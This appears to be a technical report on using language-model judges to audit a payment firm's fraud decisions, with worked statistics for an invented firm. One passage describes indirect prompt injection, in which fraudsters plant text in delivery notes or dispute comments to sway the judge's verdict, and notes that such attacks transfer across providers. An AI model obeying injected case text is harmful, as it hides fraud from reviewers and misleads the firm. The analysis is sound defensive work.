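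The system's original runs also had a simpler fault. Nobody had set how much text the judge could read, so the server cut off long prompts without warning. In a rerun with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases, but the wallet rule kept producing flags, so the system appeared to be working. The safe way to handle a missing verdict depends on the job. *SR-Fraud* treats an unreadable reply as an approval, so that a glitch can't block customers. In a review of past decisions, counting a missing verdict as agreement would hide errors, so the firm should count missing verdicts separately and raise an alarm when they become common.

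The audit has major limitations. It examined one system in depth, with open models from 2024, and only 8 of the 120 cases in the main analysis were themselves illicit transactions. The system's prompt included an instruction to follow the score, which explains some of the copying. The researchers wrote the readable money-laundering cases themselves. Payment records are easier to read than anonymous Bitcoin features, and the larger Llama model usually didn't copy a misleading score when it had readable facts. A current model with a good prompt would probably copy less, but a firm can't know how much less without running the test.

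### When the judge and the scoring model make the same mistakes

A judge that never sees the score can still repeat the scoring model's mistakes, because it reads much of the same data. Suppose the invented firm's judge misses 30% of all frauds, exactly as the scoring model does. How many of the 3,000 missed frauds it finds depends on whether the two tend to miss the same ones. If p is the share of frauds that each misses and r is the correlation between their errors, then

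share missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation of errors | Frauds that both miss | Missed frauds that the judge finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 900 | 2,100 |
| 0.21 | 1,341 | 1,659 |
| 0.6 | 2,160 | 840 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0 |

The judge catches 70% of all frauds in every row, so a test on ordinary fraud cases would give these judges the same score. The firm has to test its judge on frauds that the scoring model approved and honest payments that it declined. It can collect the frauds from chargebacks and the honest payments from random releases.

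There seems to be no published figure for the correlation between a fraud-scoring model's errors and a language-model judge's. The 0.21 in the table comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measured the average correlation between the errors of ten language-model judges choosing the better of two answers. A fraud-scoring model and a language model have less in common than two language models do, so their errors might be less correlated. But some frauds look perfectly normal in the payment record, and both models will miss them if they see only that record.

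The figure for language models does show how little a panel of judges may add. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With this correlation, even a thousand judges would provide less evidence than five independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that in up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another when every judge's vote was counted as separate evidence, but not when the test allowed for shared errors. A fraud team that counted several judges' verdicts as separate evidence would report margins of error that were too narrow.

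A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but correct answers were too often outvoted. Pinterest's three-model majority also did no better than its best model. When one judge disagrees with the rest, a fraud team may therefore do better to send the case to a person than to discard the dissenting vote.

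Using judges from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two papers used different tasks and measures, which may explain the conflict. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different kind of model built for grading against a rubric.

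Better models may share more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more alike as capability rose, even after allowing for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and warned that this could undermine the use of models to oversee other models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* adds only that higher accuracy does not necessarily make errors more independent. A more accurate judge still makes fewer mistakes, so a firm has no reason to prefer a weak one, but it shouldn't assume that an excellent judge's mistakes will be independent of other models' mistakes.

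Giving the judge different evidence probably makes it more independent of the scoring model than using a different model does. In the Coinbase data, the language model caught the burst of small frauds because it compared each payment with the customer's raw history, while CatBoost used fixed summaries of that history. A customer's reply to an automatic message would make the judge more independent still, because the scoring model never had that reply.

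### Text that the fraudster wrote

Fraudsters already choose amounts and timing to get past scoring models, and a judge model that reads text gives them something else to manipulate. Case files often contain text written by people outside the firm, such as delivery notes, payment references and dispute comments. A language model reads this text together with its instructions, so the text can influence the verdict in ways the firm did not intend. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

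Gabani cites a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5% per attempt. A fraudster can try repeatedly. If attempts succeeded independently, a fraudster who made 20 would have a 10% chance of succeeding at least once against the strongest model and an 83% chance against the weakest. Attacks that worked on one company's model also worked on others, so a panel of judges offers less protection than it appears to. The competition did not involve fraud review, and Gabani found no fraud study that had tested a complete review process against several kinds of attack.

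The damage from misleading a judge model depends on what the judge does. If it labels sampled payments, a wrong label biases the firm's estimate slightly, unless many fraudsters use the same trick. If it selects which payments people review, it could keep the fraudster's payment from every human reviewer. If it learns from similar past cases, a fraudster who can plant records among those cases may influence many later verdicts.

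*SR-Fraud* passes only an approved list of transaction details to its model and presents them as data rather than instructions, which its researchers say reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. A firm could also run the judge with and without the outside text, and have a person review any case where the verdicts differ. Leaving the text out would be safer, but in some scams the payment reference or the customer's account of events is the only sign that someone talked the victim into paying.

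## How can a few human labels correct the judge's errors?

Suppose the invented firm's judge model catches 80% of missed frauds and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments. If it read all 9,970,000 of a day's approvals, it would flag 2,400 of the 3,000 missed frauds, along with 99,670 honest payments. Anyone who took those flags at face value would report that 1.02% of approvals were fraudulent, about 34 times the true rate of 0.03%. The general formula is

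measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

0.8 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.0102

When fraud is this rare, the measured fraud rate depends mostly on the judge's false-positive rate. Even if the judge caught every fraud, the measured rate would still be 1.03%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly halve it.

The raw figure is also a poor measure of change. If missed fraud doubled to 6,000 a day, the measured rate would rise only from 1.02% to 1.05%. It would rise just as much if missed fraud stayed the same and the judge's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.024%.

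Where fraud is common, the distortion runs the other way. Among the firm's 30,000 declines, the same judge would recognise 5,600 of the 7,000 frauds and mistake 230 honest payments for fraud. It would therefore count 24,170 wrongful declines instead of 23,000. The two kinds of error cancel out only when

true rate = false-positive rate / (1 − sensitivity + false-positive rate)

which is 4.8% for this judge. Below that rate it overstates fraud, and above it the judge understates it.

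### Working backwards from the measured rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the obvious remedy in 1978, for medical screening tests. They solved the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this Rogan-Gladen correction for language-model judges. People label a set of cases, the firm runs the judge on the same cases, and the comparison gives the judge's two error rates.

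With the exact error rates, the correction recovers the true 0.03%. But the firm has to estimate them. If it uses 2,000 legitimate payments, it should see about 20 false alarms. If it happens to see 18, the corrected figure is 15,600 missed frauds a day, and if it sees 22, the figure is minus 9,600. The standard error of the corrected rate from this source alone is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000) / 0.79 ≈ 0.0028

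or 0.28 percentage points, nine times the true rate. Estimating missed fraud to within 20% would take about 16.8 million labelled legitimate payments. Reviewers working without a judge would need 319,000 reviews for the same precision.

The firm could get millions of labels without reviewers by treating old approvals that never led to a chargeback as legitimate, then run the judge on them to measure its false-positive rate. However, if that rate were 1.024% on today's payments instead of 1%, the fraud estimate would still be off by 3,000. The estimate would also leave out frauds that victims never report, because the old payments treated as legitimate would include such frauds.

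The correction is usable for the 1% of approvals with the highest scores, where 1.8% are fraudulent. If the judge has the same error rates there, it measures a fraud rate of 2.4%. A random sample with 2,000 legitimate payments would also include about 37 frauds. Using human labels for that sample to correct the judge's figure gives an estimate of 1,800 missed frauds with a standard error of about 310, while simply counting the frauds in the sample would give a standard error of about 290. The judge therefore helps only if the firm can reuse the error rates on later days without labelling more cases.

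Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting a judge with human labels gives a better estimate than a plain human count with the same number of labels, assuming that judge verdicts are free and unlimited. By their formula, correcting a judge that classified 99% of frauds and 99% of legitimate payments correctly would give a better estimate only if fraud made up more than about 1% of payments. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat the human count, although a judge on an easier benchmark was.

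### Labelling a random part of what the judge read

Another approach doesn't need the judge's error rates at all. The judge reads a large number of payments, people label a random subsample of them, and the judge's verdicts on the rest serve only to make the human figure more precise. Survey statisticians call the design two-phase or double sampling, although some work on AI judges calls it two-stage sampling. The version now common for AI judges comes from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues. A later refinement, PPI++, adds a weight λ:

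estimate = human rate in subsample + λ × (judge's rate on all payments − judge's rate in subsample)

Suppose the judge reads all 99,700 approvals in the top 1% and flags 2.43% of them. Reviewers label a random sample of 2,000 and find that 1.5% are fraudulent. The judge flagged 2.1% of that sample, so it evidently contained a slightly smaller share of suspicious payments than the whole group. With λ = 0.59, the estimated fraud rate becomes 1.5 + 0.59 × (2.43 − 2.1) ≈ 1.7%, closer to the true 1.8%.

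The estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is terrible. Because people label a random subsample, the judge's rate there equals its rate on all the payments on average, so the bracket averages zero. This would be true of a judge that flipped coins. A poor judge can add noise to the estimate but can't push it consistently up or down. (Strictly, this requires choosing λ without looking at the same labels, though the bias from doing so disappears in large samples.)

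*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best weight. When the judge labels far more payments than people do, this weight is the fraud rate among payments the judge flags minus the fraud rate among those it doesn't. It is about 0.59 in the top 1%, but 0.02 among all approvals, because almost all the flags there are false.

The saving in human reviews depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For yes-or-no verdicts,

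ρ² = λ × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With unlimited judge verdicts, the firm can reduce the number of human reviews by a fraction ρ² and keep the same precision. The table shows this reduction for judges that all catch 80% of fraud.

| Judge's false-positive rate | Reviews saved, all approvals | Reviews saved, top 1% by score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 16% | 75% |
| 0.01% | 57% | 79% |

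The original method sets λ to 1, which can make the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered Inference* gives the example of an outcome that occurs in 10% of cases, where the method helps only if the model's error rate is below about 9.5%. This limit falls roughly in proportion to the base rate, so it would be about 0.03% for the firm's approvals. The judge's error rate on those approvals is about 1%, so setting λ to 1 would make the variance 33 times that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

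Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a more general limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. In this case, the scoring model is correct on 99.97% of the payments it approves. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes on those payments, at least half of its alarms must be false, so neither λ nor the saving can exceed a half. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice.

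Chen and colleagues prove that, for any imperfect judge, even the version with λ = 1 has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. They compared the methods on real votes between AI models, using 40 to 50 human labels each time. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1, had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. The usual formula gives a width of about 0.25 for the human labels alone, so using these judges does not seem to have narrowed the intervals.

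*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that PPI++ is never less powerful than human labels alone once samples are large, but cites work by Eyre and Madras in which the original method sometimes did worse than ordinary statistics when there were very few labels. The paper's software requires at least 15 labels. A fraud team needs far more, because 5,000 random approvals contain only one or two frauds, too few to estimate λ.

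### How many human reviews a judge can save

Kim, a statistician at Stanford, turned this reasoning into a planning formula in May 2026. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts with n\*, the number of reviews that people would need without a judge. If the judge reads N cases and people review n of them at random, the precision is the same when

1 / n\* = (1 / N) × [1 + (N / n − 1) × (1 − ρ²)]

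Solving for n gives

n = N × (1 − ρ²) / (N / n\* − ρ²)

A study that would need 200 human reviews without a judge needs only 65 if a judge with ρ² = 0.7 reads 2,000 cases. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which applied the method to a live test of search rankings, points out that each further case the judge reads reduces the variance without adding bias. But each further case helps less than the one before, and the number of human reviews needed, n, can never fall below n\* × (1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

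If the judge is weak, having it score more cases saves few human reviews. In a study that would need 100 human reviews without a judge, doubling the judge's cases from 200 to 400 cuts the human reviews from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if ρ² is 0.1. The invented firm's judge has a ρ² of about 0.02 on all approvals. However many payments the judge read, the firm would still need 313,000 human reviews, compared with 319,000 without the judge.

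Kim warns that the formula needs a value of ρ² from a pilot study, and that if the pilot overestimates ρ², the main study will have too few human reviews. She recommends planning with a cautiously low value.

### Sending people more of what the judge flags

The firm can do much better by giving payments different chances of human review. Kim's estimator allows this:

estimated frauds = sum over judged payments of predicted fraud + sum over reviewed payments of (human label − predicted fraud) / chance of review

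The prediction can be badly wrong without biasing the result, because the firm sets the chances of review and so knows them exactly.

In Kim's examples, people review more cases of the types on which the judge predicts human ratings badly. This saves up to 12.9% of the reviews compared with giving every case an equal chance of review, but barely 2% when the judge's performance differs less between types. Her examples assume that human ratings vary equally within each type, but fraud labels vary far more among the payments that the firm's judge flags, about 2.4% of which are fraudulent, than among the rest, where the rate is 0.006%.

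Suppose the judge reads 100,000 random approvals a day and flags about 1,024 of them, of which 24 are fraudulent. The fifty reviewers check every flagged payment and use their remaining 3,976 reviews on a random sample of the other 98,976. They find about 24 missed frauds a day, compared with 1.5 in a simple random sample. The standard error of the estimated daily total falls from 2,450 to about 1,310, so the firm can estimate missed fraud to within 20% in 18 days instead of 64. Using the judge this way saves about 70% of the reviews, compared with 2% when people labelled payments at random. The saving can exceed the limit of one half because that limit was derived for the case where every payment has the same chance of human review.

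Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the six or so frauds a day that the judge reads and doesn't flag. Reviewers find one of these about once every five days, and each one they find counts as nearly 2,500 missed frauds in the estimate, so a single day's figure is still unreliable. But a firm that dropped the random reviews of unflagged payments to save time would have no estimate of how many frauds its judge misses.

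### Pinterest's rules for label errors

Pinterest, which uses its system for content moderation rather than fraud, usually publishes an uncorrected figure. Dobi and colleagues advise applying the Rogan-Gladen correction once the judge's false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the judge and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. Below those levels, they prefer to monitor the error rates, because the correction also adds noise.

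Pinterest chooses the judge's prompts mainly to keep false positives low, as long as sensitivity stays acceptable, and spends most of its validation labels on content that breaks no rule. If an investigation confirms that the judge has become biased, Pinterest re-estimates the error rates and corrects the published figures for the affected days.

At the invented firm, the judge's false-positive rate is 98% of the measured rate, so the rule is to correct. But the correction is least precise when the two rates are this close. To keep its false-positive rate under a tenth of the measured rate, the judge could wrongly flag only about one legitimate payment in 37,000. Confirming an error rate that low would take more than 110,000 labelled legitimate payments with no false alarms.

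Pinterest's rule for choosing validation cases transfers more easily. People label a random subsample of its daily sample, and their labels are weighted in the same way as the main estimate. The subsample should be random because a judge may make more errors on some kinds of case than others. Suppose the firm measured its judge on old fraud alerts, which are mostly high-scoring payments, and found a false-positive rate of 10%. If the rate across all approvals were 1%, the corrected share of missed fraud would come out at about minus 13%.

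### Why agreement is a poor test

Firms often justify using a judge by how often it agrees with people. The invented firm's judge would agree with perfectly accurate reviewers on 99.0% of approvals, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99.97% while catching no fraud. A test on 2,000 random approvals would probably contain no fraud, so the judge could score highly even if it couldn't recognise fraud.

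Kim objects to the usual practice of measuring agreement on a convenient set of cases, declaring the judge valid and then discarding the human labels. Average agreement can also hide large differences within a task. In a study of empathic communication that she cites, agreement between experts and a language model (weighted kappa) ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the task.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. A judge that never flags anything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. J can expose a useless judge, but it doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't show whether a judge is good enough when fraud is rare. The firm's judge has a J of 0.79, but 98% of its flags on approved payments are wrong. The firm should also calculate ρ² on the payments it wants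 to measure.

### Renewing the labels after a change

A judge's error rates apply only to the model and prompt they were measured with. Dobi and colleagues tested two configurations of GPT-5.4, one of which received the complete policy document. In one policy area, the two configurations differed by 10 percentage points in sensitivity and 5 in false-positive rate. At the invented firm, a 5-point rise in the false-positive rate would immediately increase the measured rate of missed fraud from about 1% to 6%. Pinterest therefore re-tests its judge on expert-labelled cases at every model update. It also keeps the model version fixed where it can, since providers may update a model at any time.

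Fiedler notes that the firm can run a new judge on cases people have already labelled, instead of collecting new labels, provided those cases still represent what the firm is measuring.

Replacing the scoring model is more serious, because it changes which payments the firm approves and which frauds it misses. Fiedler shows how badly old error rates can mislead in an experiment where language models graded two other models' exam answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, Gemma fell 33 points behind, and the confidence interval ruled out a tie. The shared rates were wrong because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points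 instead of 4.8, so even that estimate was poor with such a weak judge.

Labels can also go out of date even when nobody has changed any software. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the base rate among labelled cases differs from the rate among live ones. If the firm kept using last month's labels after missed fraud had doubled, its estimate would rise only from 3,000 to about 3,060 with λ at 0.02. The Rogan-Gladen correction doesn't have this problem as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but a new kind of fraud may well change them. Labelling a fresh random subsample every day is the safest solution, and the fifty reviewers can do that.

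### When the human labels are wrong too

All these methods treat the human label as correct. Kim says that her method does not handle unreliable reviewers, and Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure. If reviewers make mistakes, prediction-powered inference gives an unbiased estimate of the amount of fraud they would have reported if they had reviewed every payment, which may be far from the actual amount.

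Suppose the reviewers catch half of the missed frauds and wrongly flag one honest approval in 1,000. If they checked every approval, they would report about 11,500 missed frauds a day, nearly four times the real number. Adding judge verdicts would make the firm more certain of the wrong figure. If the judge and the reviewers made the same mistakes, comparing their labels would not reveal those mistakes, and the judge would appear more accurate than it was. Reviewers should therefore label a case before they see the judge's verdict.

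False alarms by reviewers are fairly easy to fix. Under the plan above, the reviewers would label about 17 payments a day as fraudulent, 12 of them correctly, and a senior analyst could contact the customer behind each one. Frauds that the reviewers miss are harder to fix, because nobody has a reason to look at those payments again. Taking a majority vote among reviewers and adding known frauds to their cases also help here. Pinterest compares its judge with the majority label from three people before launching a new measurement. Months later, chargebacks will reveal some of the frauds that both the judge and the reviewers missed, and the firm can then correct its old labels.

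## Which wrong decisions does each arrangement miss?

The invented firm makes 26,000 wrong decisions a day, including 23,000 wrongful declines and 3,000 missed frauds. Its fifty reviewers can read 5,000 cases, and which errors they find depends mostly on how the firm chooses those cases. The table compares five ways of choosing. It assumes that reviewers are always right, and that the judge model catches 80% of missed frauds and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments, regardless of the payment's fraud score.

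| What people review | Payments the judge reads | Cases competing for 5,000 reviews | Missed frauds found | Wrongful declines found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random declines | 0 | 30,000 | 0 | 3,830 |
| Random approvals | 0 | 9,970,000 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Random approvals from the top 1% by score | 0 | 99,700 | 90 | 0 |
| Judge's flags in the top 1% | 99,700 | 2,420 | 1,440 | 0 (2,580 reviews left over) |
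| Judge's flags among all approvals | 9,970,000 | 102,070 | 118 | 0 |

The top 1% of approvals by score contains 1,800 missed frauds and 97,900 honest payments. The judge flags 1,440 of the frauds and 979 of the honest payments, and people can check every flag. When the judge reads all the approvals, it flags 2,400 frauds and 99,670 honest payments. Only 2.35% of those flags are frauds, so a random sample of 5,000 flags contains about 118 frauds.

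In the last row, the judge reads a hundred times as many payments as in the row above, but the reviewers find only a twelfth as many frauds. The extra flags are mostly false alarms, which take up reviews that could have caught real frauds. Reviewers could check every flag within 5,000 reviews only if the judge wrongly flagged at most 2,600 of the 9,967,000 honest payments, a false-positive rate of 0.026%. The Fraud Investigation Assistant's false-positive rate on simulated payments was about 2.4%.

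### Making full coverage work

Reviewing a random sample of the flags is a poor way to use them. If reviewers started with the flags that had the highest fraud scores, they would find the same 1,440 frauds in the top 1%, then use their other 2,580 reviews on flags from the remaining approvals and find about 25 more. The judge would need to read only about 256,000 of those remaining approvals, chosen at random, to produce enough flags.

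A second judge could make a bigger difference. Suppose a stronger model re-read all 102,070 flags and its errors were independent of the first judge's. It would pass on 1,920 frauds and about 1,000 false alarms, which the reviewers could easily handle, and they would find more fraud than in any row of the table. But the payments that the first judge got wrong are likely to be unusual, such as a first purchase from abroad, and the second may well get them wrong too. If it repeated half of the false alarms, about 51,800 flags would remain, and 5,000 of them would contain only 185 frauds. To cut the flags to a number the reviewers could handle, it would have to clear 97% of the honest payments that the first judge had flagged, which new evidence is more likely to achieve than another model.

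The targeted judge has a similar weakness. Honest payments in the top 1% look more suspicious than most, so the judge's false-positive rate is probably higher there than elsewhere. If that rate exceeded 3.6%, the judge would flag more payments than the 5,000 reviews could cover. At 10%, the reviews would find about 640 frauds instead of 1,440.

Even a perfect judge could not find more than 1,800 frauds in the top 1%. The other 1,200 have low scores, and the judge never reads them. The firm could use its 2,580 spare reviews to look for some of them, or for other errors:

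| Use of the spare reviews | Errors found per day |
| --- | --- |
| Random declines | 1,980 wrongful declines |
| Random approvals outside the top 1% | 0.3 missed frauds |
| Random approvals in the top 1% that the judge did not flag | 10 missed frauds |
| Judge's flags from 256,000 random approvals outside the top 1% | 25 missed frauds |

With the first option, the firm finds 1,440 missed frauds and 1,980 wrongful declines a day. If it reviewed only declines, it would find about 1,850 more wrongful declines but none of the missed frauds. The first option is therefore better if a missed fraud costs more than about 1.3 times as much as a wrongful decline. By the online retailer's weights, a missed fraud costs 3.75 times as much for payments of equal value. The second and third options find very little, but only random checks of payments that the judge didn't flag can show how much fraud the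 judge misses.

### A judge that follows the score

All the judge's figures are based on the assumption that it assesses each payment independently. But the judge audited in *Who Makes the Decision?* largely followed the score it was shown. When the researchers varied that score, the judge flagged nothing at 0.1 or 0.3, 15% of the time at 0.5, and everything at 0.7 and 0.9.

At the invented firm, the effect of such a judge would depend on where the switch lies. If it lies above the scores of all approved payments, the judge flags nothing, and reviewers who rely on its flags find no fraud. If it lies low enough for the judge to flag the whole top 1%, the reviewers choose 5,000 from 99,700 payments and find 90 frauds, as they would without a judge. If the judge read every approval and flagged the 102,070 with the highest scores, they would find about 88. The firm could have sorted the payments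 by score instead of paying for a judge.

Hiding the score can lead to too many flags instead of too few. In the audited system, which looked for illicit Bitcoin transactions, a person would have seen 35% of the illicit cases and 50% of the lawful ones when the scores were visible, though there were only eight illicit transactions. When the researchers hid the scores, all eight reached a person, but so did every lawful case with one model and 73% of them with another, which is more than a payment firm could hire people to review.

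### Before or after the money moves

Finding a wrong decision is useful only while the firm can still act on it. With cards, the money moves after approval, at settlement, according to the developer guide paydev. A firm that finds a missed fraud before settlement may be able to cancel the payment or stop the merchant from sending the goods.

When a payment is irreversible, reviewing it after approval usually can't protect that payment, though it can protect the next one. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) study payments that AI agents make without a person confirming each one. On the system they measured, the agent pays before it receives anything, and the payment can't be reversed once settled. They contrast this with checkout systems that authorise a payment first and collect the money later.

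Queue size also affects how soon a person sees a case. If the firm spreads its reviewers evenly over 24 hours, they can check about 3.5 cases a minute. The judge on the top 1% produces 1.7 flags a minute, so people could review most of them within minutes, except during busy periods. The judge on all approvals produces 71 flags a minute, and nearly all of those payments would settle before anyone looked at them.

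The firm could instead hold each flagged payment until someone reviews it. This would delay 979 honest customers a day with the targeted judge and 99,670 with the full-coverage judge. The larger figure is more than four times the number of honest customers the firm now wrongly declines, and most of the 99,670 would never get a review.

A judge can read payments before the firm approves them only if it is fast enough. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose judges, though not on fraud. The median response time was 0.15 seconds for JEV, a service that returns a verdict and probabilities but no written reasons, and 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra at a low reasoning setting. The slowest responses matter more than the median when a customer is waiting at a till, and one model took more than 23 seconds in 5% of cases. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware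 Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), a language model reviewed 31% of cases. The 95th-percentile decision time rose from 0.2 to almost 23 seconds and the mean cost of analysis roughly doubled, while F1 improved by only 0.004. A slow judge is better suited to online orders that ship hours later.

Srivastava and Paul point out that some checks need only the payment itself, while others need the customer's history. A firm can run the first kind immediately and refuse the payment if the data are missing. It can't refuse every payment that lacks a history, because that would shut out all new customers. A patient fraudster can also build up a misleading history.

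The 3,830 wrongful declines in the first row are a less impressive result given how late the reviews happen. When the firm declines a payment in a shop, the customer will have used another card or gone home long before a reviewer reaches the case. The reviewer can still unblock the card, but the sale is probably lost.

### Patterns spread over many payments

A reviewer or judge who reads one payment at a time can miss a fraud that is visible only when several payments are read together. Suppose a ring makes 40 fraudulent payments a day with the same delivery address, and each looks ordinary on its own. With 5,000 random reviews a day, two of the ring's payments would appear in the same day's sample about once in 14 years. The firm should choose some accounts, devices or addresses at random and have reviewers read all the recent payments linked to each one together, which is more efficient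 than enlarging the random sample.

Srivastava and Paul tested a detection system on simulated spending by AI agents, with prices and failure rates based on real traffic. In four of the twenty kinds of fraud they simulated, each payment complied with the rules. The system caught 89% of the sequences in which amounts crept upwards and 53% of those that split a large payment into small ones. It caught none of those that rotated between recipients and 6% of those that disguised the service being bought, while flagging 6.5% of honest sessions. Each of the four detection rates is based on only about 30 sessions and could be off by 19 percentage points. The researchers also work for Gordon AI, which sells services in this area. Still, fraud that breaks no rule on any single payment was evidently hard to catch, even when the system could use payment history.

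Adding a detector for each pattern creates the same capacity problem as the full-coverage judge. In their system, seven detectors that each flagged 10% of honest traffic would together have sent 47% of it for review, so they set one limit for the combined score. The invented firm would also have to fit all its detectors' flags into the same 5,000 reviews.

### Customers an average hides

Suppose recent immigrants make 1% of the firm's legitimate payments, and the firm wrongly declines 2% of those payments because the customers have little credit or spending history. That is about 2,000 wrongful declines a day, and almost nine times the average rate. The firm's headline figures would not show the problem, because the overall rate is still 0.23%.

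Four of the five arrangements would never find a pattern of wrongful declines in one group, because their reviewers read only approvals. Reviewers who read 5,000 random declines a day would see about 330 of these wrongful declines, but the firm would notice the pattern only by comparing the reviewers' results by group. Counting declines by group isn't enough, since a high decline rate could also mean more attempted fraud. For a group with only 1,000 legitimate payments a day, the reviewers would see about three wrongful declines a day and need a month to collect a hundred.

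A judge model can add its own biases. Gabani cites research showing that sending uncertain cases to people can treat groups unequally. Gabani also cites a content moderation audit in which language models rated identical sentences as more toxic when they were written in African American English. A judge that reads customers' messages or dispute comments might make a similar mistake. The firm should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each large group, and check whose payments it abstains on.

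### A few large losses and many small ones

The table counts a $5,000 fraud the same as a $5 one. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 missed frauds average $5,000 each and the rest average about $50. The firm would then lose about $300,000 a day, half of it to those 30 frauds.

If the targeted judge catches large and small frauds equally well, it finds 48% of the frauds and 48% of the money. If the firm also approves 2,500 payments a day that are about as large as the 30 large frauds, its 2,580 spare reviews would cover all of them and find the 16 or so large frauds that the judge missed. That would raise the number of frauds found by about 1% and the share of money found to 74%. The gain could be greater if the judge is weak on large payments, as the language model in the Coinbase data was.

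At the other extreme, a review can cost far more than the payment it examines. Srivastava and Paul report a median payment of $0.007, so a $1 review would cost about 143 times as much. People can't sensibly review such payments one by one, but a thief who takes a fraction of a cent from millions of them can still steal a lot. The firm has to review accounts or merchants instead and add up what each has taken.

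### What the judge costs to run

The highest published price for a judge model is now almost 300 times the lowest. Li and colleagues estimated fees for short judging tasks in September 2026, and the last two columns apply those fees to the invented firm.

| Judge | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Top 1% of approvals, per day | All approvals, per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JEV | $0.044 | $4 | $440 |
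| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | $39 | $3,900 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | $1,210 | $121,500 |

At an average loss of $100 per fraud, the targeted judge leads reviewers to $144,000 of fraud a day, so even the most expensive model is cheap by comparison. If GPT-6 Astra read every approval, it would cost $121,500 a day and lead reviewers to $11,800 of fraud. Reviewers are a large part of the cost in either case. At $30 an hour, fifty reviewers would cost $12,000 for an eight-hour day, so full coverage would cost slightly more than the fraud it finds even if the judge were free.

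Real case files would cost more to judge than the table shows, because JEV charges by input length and the table's fee implies only about 1,000 tokens per case. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026), which tested judges on longer records of what AI agents had done, puts JEV's fee at about $0.20 per 1,000 valid verdicts. In those tests, JEV returned a valid verdict in 95.5% of cases, and the worst model did so in only 58.8%. If the invented firm's judge failed on 4.5% of the top 1% of payments, about 4,500 payments would have no verdict, far more than the spare reviews could cover.

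A cheap judge may also be less accurate on hard tasks. In Li and colleagues' tests, JEV was 1.7 percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra overall but 7 to 28 points behind on questions of expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic. Fraud review could be easy or hard for such a judge, because some cases are obvious from the file and others require comparing many past payments.

Li and colleagues accept the cheap judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to the stronger model. On 1,610 test items, this was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of tasks, 74% of cases went to the stronger model and the method cut the cost by only a quarter. It saves money only where the cheap judge is often confident, and it fails if the cheap judge is confidently wrong. A firm would have to set the confidence threshold on its own labelled cases, and should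 add known frauds to them because approvals contain so little fraud.

### Fraudsters who learn where nobody looks

Fraudsters can also change their behavior in response to the firm's reviews, which the discussion so far has ignored. If the firm checks only the top 1% of payments by score, fraudsters can make small test payments, see which cards and accounts aren't blocked, and switch to the kinds of payment that get through.

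Game theorists have studied this problem since the arms control debates of the 1960s, according to a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), *Inspection games*. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is obeying the rules, and that party chooses whether and where to break them. The inspector wants to deter violations or, failing that, to detect them soon and with high probability (Avenhaus 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*).

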